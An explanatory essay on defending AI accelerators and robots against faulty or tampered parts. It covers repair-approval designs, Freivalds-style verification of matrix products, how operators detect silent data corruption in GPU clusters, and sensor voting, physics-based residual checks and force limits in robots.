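The warning must appear where someone will see it, and the repairer must not be able to erase the log. The machine could send a signed copy of each log entry to the owner's phone. The log would also help a later buyer or an accident investigator. A frightening message can drive customers away from unapproved parts almost as effectively as a lock, so the warning should state only what the machine has checked, such as "this motor has no certificate from the maker", without calling the part dangerous.

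Reducing speed works because a moving arm's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second has one-sixteenth of the energy it has at 1 metre per second. But a tampered drive can exceed a speed limit sent by the main computer, so another component has to enforce it, for example by limiting the power to that joint. A humanoid also can't walk safely with weak legs. Oregon's ban seems to prohibit this design for household robots because the design reduces performance.

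Under an owner-approval design, the robot detects a new part, reads its public key and asks the owner to confirm it through an account or a physical key that the shop doesn't have. In Colledanchise's example, an owner who expected only a new arm would see that the camera had changed too. The owner still can't tell whether the new arm is safe, and the protection disappears if the owner gives the shop the password. This design suits data centres because a company can keep its approval keys away from the technicians who handle the hardware. It also keeps working after the maker closes, as long as it doesn't depend on the maker's servers.

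Independent certification helps owners who can't judge a part themselves. A laboratory tests a type of part, and the machine accepts parts whose certificates trace back to any of several approved laboratories. If testing a joint drive cost $20,000, it would add $2 to each drive when 10,000 are made but $400 when only 50 are made, so costs would rise most for spare parts for old or rare robots. Certification can't reveal whether someone altered a particular drive after the laboratory tested its design. Oregon's law would probably prohibit this restriction in household products, since the machine would still reject working parts without a certificate.

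For most machines, owner approval with a log that the repairer can't erase seems the best compromise. It would catch a swapped camera without giving the maker control over every repair. The case for requiring certified drives is stronger for robots that work among strangers, because the people nearest the robot have no say in its repair. An identity check adds nothing for a gearbox or shell that has no cryptographic key, so a maker who blocks those parts should have to give a different reason.

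### Values and missing numbers

Some of this dispute is about values, and more data wouldn't settle that part. One person may think owners are entitled to take risks with their own machines, while another may care more about a patient the machine lifts. People can also reasonably disagree about how much waste and expense is worth accepting to prevent a rare crime.

The factual question is how often independent repair introduces a harmful part that a lock would have stopped. Suppose a repair saves the owner $27,000, roughly the difference between the Chinese repair prices and a new $30,000 accelerator. On cost alone, blocking the repair makes sense only if

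chance of such a part × damage it would do > $27,000.

If the damage would be $100,000, the chance has to exceed 27 per cent, which is unlikely. If a stolen AI model would cost the owner $10 million, a chance of about one in 370 repairs is enough. A leading AI company and a small firm renting out old GPUs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

Nobody seems to know how often independent repairs introduce harmful parts. There is no public case of an independent repairer planting one in a robot or an accelerator, but few people look for such cases, and the Chinese workshops and their customers avoid attention. Legislators haven't asked for the number. Oregon ordered a report on complaints that makers had withheld parts, tools or documentation, but not a count of harmful repairs.

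An auditor could measure how often repairs introduce harmful parts by sending machines with recorded parts to repair shops and inspecting them on return. About 1,100 repairs without a harmful part would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 370. The two Chinese firms say they can handle up to 700 chips a month between them, so the trade is large enough for such a study. The auditor should also send the same machines to authorised centres, because a lock that moves repairs there improves security only if those centres do better.

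## How can a system stay safe with a bad part inside?

Some bad parts will pass every inspection, so designers also have to limit what one bad part can do. For an accelerator, that mostly means checking its results on other hardware. For a robot, it means comparing its sensors with one another and limiting its movement in ways that its main computer can't override.

### Checking an answer more cheaply than computing it

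Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking the product takes far less work than calculating it.

Suppose an accelerator receives the matrices A and B and returns C, which should equal A × B. A separate computer picks a random vector r, a column of n numbers that are each 0 or 1, and tests whether

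A × (B × r) = C × r.

A correct C always passes, because A × (B × r) equals (A × B) × r. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each time takes n² multiplications. If n is 4,096, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing A × B.

In a small example, A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but a faulty chip returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. There are four possible random vectors.

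| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The test catches this error half the time, and any other error at least that often. Each wrong number in C is multiplied by one entry of r. Whatever the other entries are, at most one of the two possible values for that entry can make the errors in the row cancel out. After 20 rounds, each with a new vector, the chance of missing a wrong product is below one in a million. The entries of r can also come from a larger range. In the version used by *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for checking language models that run on someone else's hardware, one round misses an error with probability at most one divided by the number of possible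 values.

This check saves no work when the accelerator multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as it does when a language model generates text for one user. *Slalom* (2018) solves this problem for models whose weights stay fixed during use. The checker multiplies r by the weights once, in advance, and stores the result. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each later check takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million. This shortcut doesn't work in training, where the weights change at every step.

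The checker also has to keep r secret. If a tampered chip had r = (1, 1) in advance, it could return [19 22; 44 49] in the example above. Two numbers are wrong, but the second row still adds up to 93, so the test passes. The design in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) also treats the host computer as untrusted. The module that needs the product freezes the claimed answer, then draws a secret random vector and runs the test inside a protected program.

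#### What the test misses

The test shows that C is the product of A and B, but not that A and B are the right matrices. If someone altered the network's weights before they reached the checker, the chip would compute the wrong network consistently and pass every time. The checker needs its own copy of the weights, or at least a trusted hash of them.

A chip that runs the check itself can report a match even when there isn't one, so the check has to run on different hardware. *Slalom* runs it in a trusted execution environment on the host, but this is a weaker safeguard when the attacker owns the server, because of the interposer attacks on server memory.

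Freivalds' test also covers only matrix products, so the host has to recompute the other steps. The test should catch a HAMLOCK Trojan that raises one of the final scores if the host checks the last layer and chooses the answer itself. If the chip reports only the chosen answer, the host has nothing to check. The test can't detect a chip that calculates correctly but leaks the weights, or protect a processor from a voltage regulator that destroys it.

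### How operators find faulty chips today

Accelerators sometimes give wrong answers without any sabotage. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the hardware raises no error. The published estimates of how often it happens are similar:

- The team that trained Google's Gemini models estimated that it could affect training every one to two weeks, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *TrainSDC*.
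- In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs that had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, with 1.4 per cent of failures coming from silent corruption. That is about one every eight days.
- In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

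The true rates may be higher, because operators can only count errors they notice. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the total, and engineers often had to investigate them by hand.

Zheng and colleagues, who work with ByteDance, examined 23 defective GPUs and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the GPUs entered service, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year. Some GPUs failed only with certain kinds of calculation or certain ranges of numbers. The rarest fault appeared in about one in 100 million repetitions of the same work. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

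ByteDance now looks for these chips by repeating the work that went wrong. Its system, SDCHunter, reloads a saved copy of the model, splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. Healthy GPUs should produce identical results, down to the last bit, if engineers have fixed the order of every calculation. Fixing the order slowed training by less than 0.01 per cent. A mismatch narrows the search to one group of machines. If it isn't clear which half is right, a third run on spare machines identifies it. Training can resume within an hour without the suspect group.

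SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted the paper. It scored 100 per cent on real cases, but these were all GPUs already confirmed as faulty, so we can't tell from that score how many it missed. Its 91 per cent score on artificial faults is more informative.

#### Catching errors during training

Lei and colleagues built Aegis, which checks calculations while training continues. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. Aegis compares short fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical. It also runs a simplified Freivalds test in which every entry of the vector r is 1.

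Rounding makes that second check difficult. Training usually stores numbers in a 16-bit format, and the rounding errors can hide the errors the check looks for, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) also notes. Aegis adds up the results while they are still in 32-bit form inside the chip. Checks on the 16-bit results reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger.

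The 18 incidents that Aegis found came from 13 GPUs, and only three caused a visible failure such as an invalid number. Aegis slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Other checks found only one faulty GPU that it had missed, although Lei and colleagues can't rule out more. Of eight machines with known faults, Aegis detected all eight and the maker's diagnostic tests detected two. The comparison is a little unfair to the maker's tests, because these machines had passed stress tests before entering service.

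Xia and colleagues inserted errors into small language models during training to see which did the most damage. Errors in the "query" and "key" values, which a model uses to decide which earlier words matter, barely changed its measured performance at first but did the most lasting harm. Errors elsewhere often caused a sharp change that faded. An operator who watches only the performance curve would therefore miss some of the worst errors. Calculating the query and key values twice, along with some simpler checks, slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. The experiments covered only passing faults, which don't affect both calculations in the same way.

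#### Faulty chips and tampered chips

These systems would be much weaker against a Trojan, because they rely on a bad chip's results varying between runs or differing from its neighbours' results. Every fault that Lei and colleagues saw was erratic. When the checksum flags a calculation, Aegis repeats it on the training GPUs and reports a fault only if the results differ. A Trojan that caused the same error both times would look like rounding noise, although a separate warning for extreme values might still flag it. An attacker could also choose errors that cancel out when every entry of r is 1.

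SDCHunter would have a similar problem if a foundry had put the same Trojan in every GPU. Both halves of the cluster would receive the data that triggers it and produce the same wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparison fails when every copy is wrong in the same way, and would then use machines known to be good and the maker's own tests, but there would be no good machines of that type.

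A secret random test on another processor would be better, and an operator could reduce the computation it needs by checking only a sample. If the operator checks 1 per cent of matrix products, an attacker who corrupts 500 of them has less than a 1 per cent chance of going undetected. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer would go undetected 99 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore protects a long training run much better than it protects a single important decision.

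### Comparing a robot's sensors

A robot's designer can fit three sensors that measure the same thing and use the middle reading. If three encoders on a joint report 30, 30.2 and 75 degrees, the controller uses 30.2, and the bad encoder has almost no effect. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong.

If each of three encoders has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03 per cent. If one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that affects all three, such as a bad batch, the chance rises to about 0.12 per cent. If a saboteur supplied all three encoders, voting gives no protection.

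Sensors from different makers can also share a trigger. The SenTrojan tilt sensors gave false readings in response to sound at the right pitch, and one loudspeaker could reach every sensor in a robot's body. An attacker who had altered two of three sensors could outvote the genuine one. Using different kinds of sensor, such as an encoder, an inertial sensor and a camera, makes this harder because no single signal is likely to affect them all. The evidence for such defences is thin, though. Surve and colleagues found that researchers usually test sensor defences against one kind of attack at a time, rather than against coordinated attacks on several sensors.

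#### Comparing readings with physics

A robot can also check its sensors against a model of how it moves. If a wheeled robot was at the 2-metre mark and drove forwards at 0.5 metres per second for a tenth of a second, it should now be at 2.05 metres. The difference between the prediction and the reading is called the residual, and a large residual triggers an alarm.

An early system of this kind was RoboADS, which Pinyao Guo and colleagues presented in 2018 and tested on two types of mobile robot. It considers several explanations at once, each based on the assumption that certain sensors are working. For each explanation, it estimates the robot's position from those sensors and compares the other sensors' readings with the estimate. It identifies which sensor is wrong by picking the explanation that fits best. It can also detect when a motor isn't following the controller's commands. The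 tests included signal interference, false sensor signals, malicious code and jammed wheels. For the method to work, at least one explanation must be true, so it fails if an attacker controls every set of sensors that could locate the robot.

Attackers can also add error gradually. Suppose a robot checks its position ten times a second, predicts each reading from the previous one, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 2 centimetres. If a tampered sensor's error grows by 1 millimetre with each reading, the difference stays well below the threshold. After a minute, the robot is 60 centimetres from its calculated position, which is enough to drive off a loading dock.

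Adding up the residuals over time makes this attack harder, but the system has to ignore some error because real wheels slip and real sensors drift. If it ignores 2 millimetres per reading, an attack that stays below that limit still works. In 2019 Pritam Dash, Mehdi Karimibiuki and Karthik Pattabiraman demonstrated such attacks on real and simulated drones and rovers. They learned how much error the detectors tolerated and stayed below it. A tighter threshold would catch more of these attacks but cause more false alarms, each of which may stop the robot.

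A physical model is therefore best at limiting how fast an attacker can do harm. That may be enough if the robot regularly checks its position by other means, such as by returning to a charging station at a known location.

### Limits on force and speed

Separate hardware can limit the harm even if the robot's software believes false readings. Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy different parts of the body can withstand. A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k and the colliding mass is m, the peak force F gives

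maximum speed = F ÷ √(k × m).

With a limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 8 kilograms, the arm should move no faster than about 0.63 metres per second.

A limit is much more reliable when it sits outside the part it controls, so the hardware that enforces this one needs its own sensor and its own way to cut the motor's power. If it shares an encoder with the main controller, a frozen reading will mislead both. The voltage-regulator attack on server processors shows a similar weakness, because software could switch off protection built into the regulator.

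Stopping also takes time. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres if the safety hardware needs 50 milliseconds to react, and another 10 centimetres if it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Cutting a humanoid's power can make it fall, so the safety hardware may have to keep the legs working while it stops the arms. Force and speed limits also don't prevent harm from normal movements, such as a care robot handing over the wrong medicine.

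A safety system's certificate gives little assurance against sabotage. Feng and colleagues explain that older safety standards, such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, address random hardware failures and systematic software faults. An estimate that a safety controller will fail once in a thousand years applies only if nobody has altered it. But a safety controller has a small, fixed job, so an owner can inspect its firmware more easily than the main computer's.

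### Different suppliers and separate wiring

Buying parts from several suppliers makes it harder for one saboteur to control a whole machine, but it also increases the chance that at least one part is bad. Suppose each supplier independently has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest. If a robot's three encoders come from one supplier, there is a 1 per cent chance that all three are bad. If they come from three suppliers, the chance that at least one is bad rises to about 3 per cent, but the chance that two or more are bad is only about 0.03 per cent. Using several suppliers helps here because the robot takes a majority vote of the encoder readings, so it can tolerate one bad encoder.

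Using several suppliers can make secrets less safe. If a company keeps copies of a model on accelerators from three makers, a thief needs a Trojan in only one maker's accelerators. A company that mainly fears theft may do better with one supplier that it has examined closely.

Parts from different suppliers may also share weaknesses. Two encoder brands may contain the same sensing chip, which a buyer could discover only from a detailed parts list. In a 1986 software experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain. Hardware may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to multiply the failure probabilities of parts just because they come from different suppliers.

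Using parts from different makers costs more in testing, spare parts and software. For accelerators, it also makes errors harder to find. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the number of GPUs in a training job could alter its results more than a faulty GPU did. Chips from different makers round numbers differently, so an operator comparing their results would have to ignore small differences and would miss small errors. Freivalds' test with exact arithmetic avoids this problem because the checker doesn't have to use the same kind of chip.

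Giving each joint its own connection to the main computer stops a tampered wrist from imitating the elbow, although the wrist can still send false readings about itself. Separate connections add cables, connectors and weight, which is a particular problem in arms, where wires bend with every movement. They can also allow faster control. A full message on a standard CAN bus takes at least 0.1 milliseconds, so seven joints that each exchange two messages per cycle can't run at 1,000 cycles per second on one bus.

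A cheaper option is a gateway, a small computer between groups of parts that passes on only permitted messages. It might let the wrist report its own position but block any message from the wrist that is labelled as coming from the elbow. Everything else then depends on the gateway. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely in 2015. The car didn't require signed code, so the researchers could reprogram the gateway chip and send commands to the steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A gateway with signed firmware would have made that attack harder, but a dishonest supplier could still alter the gateway before delivery.
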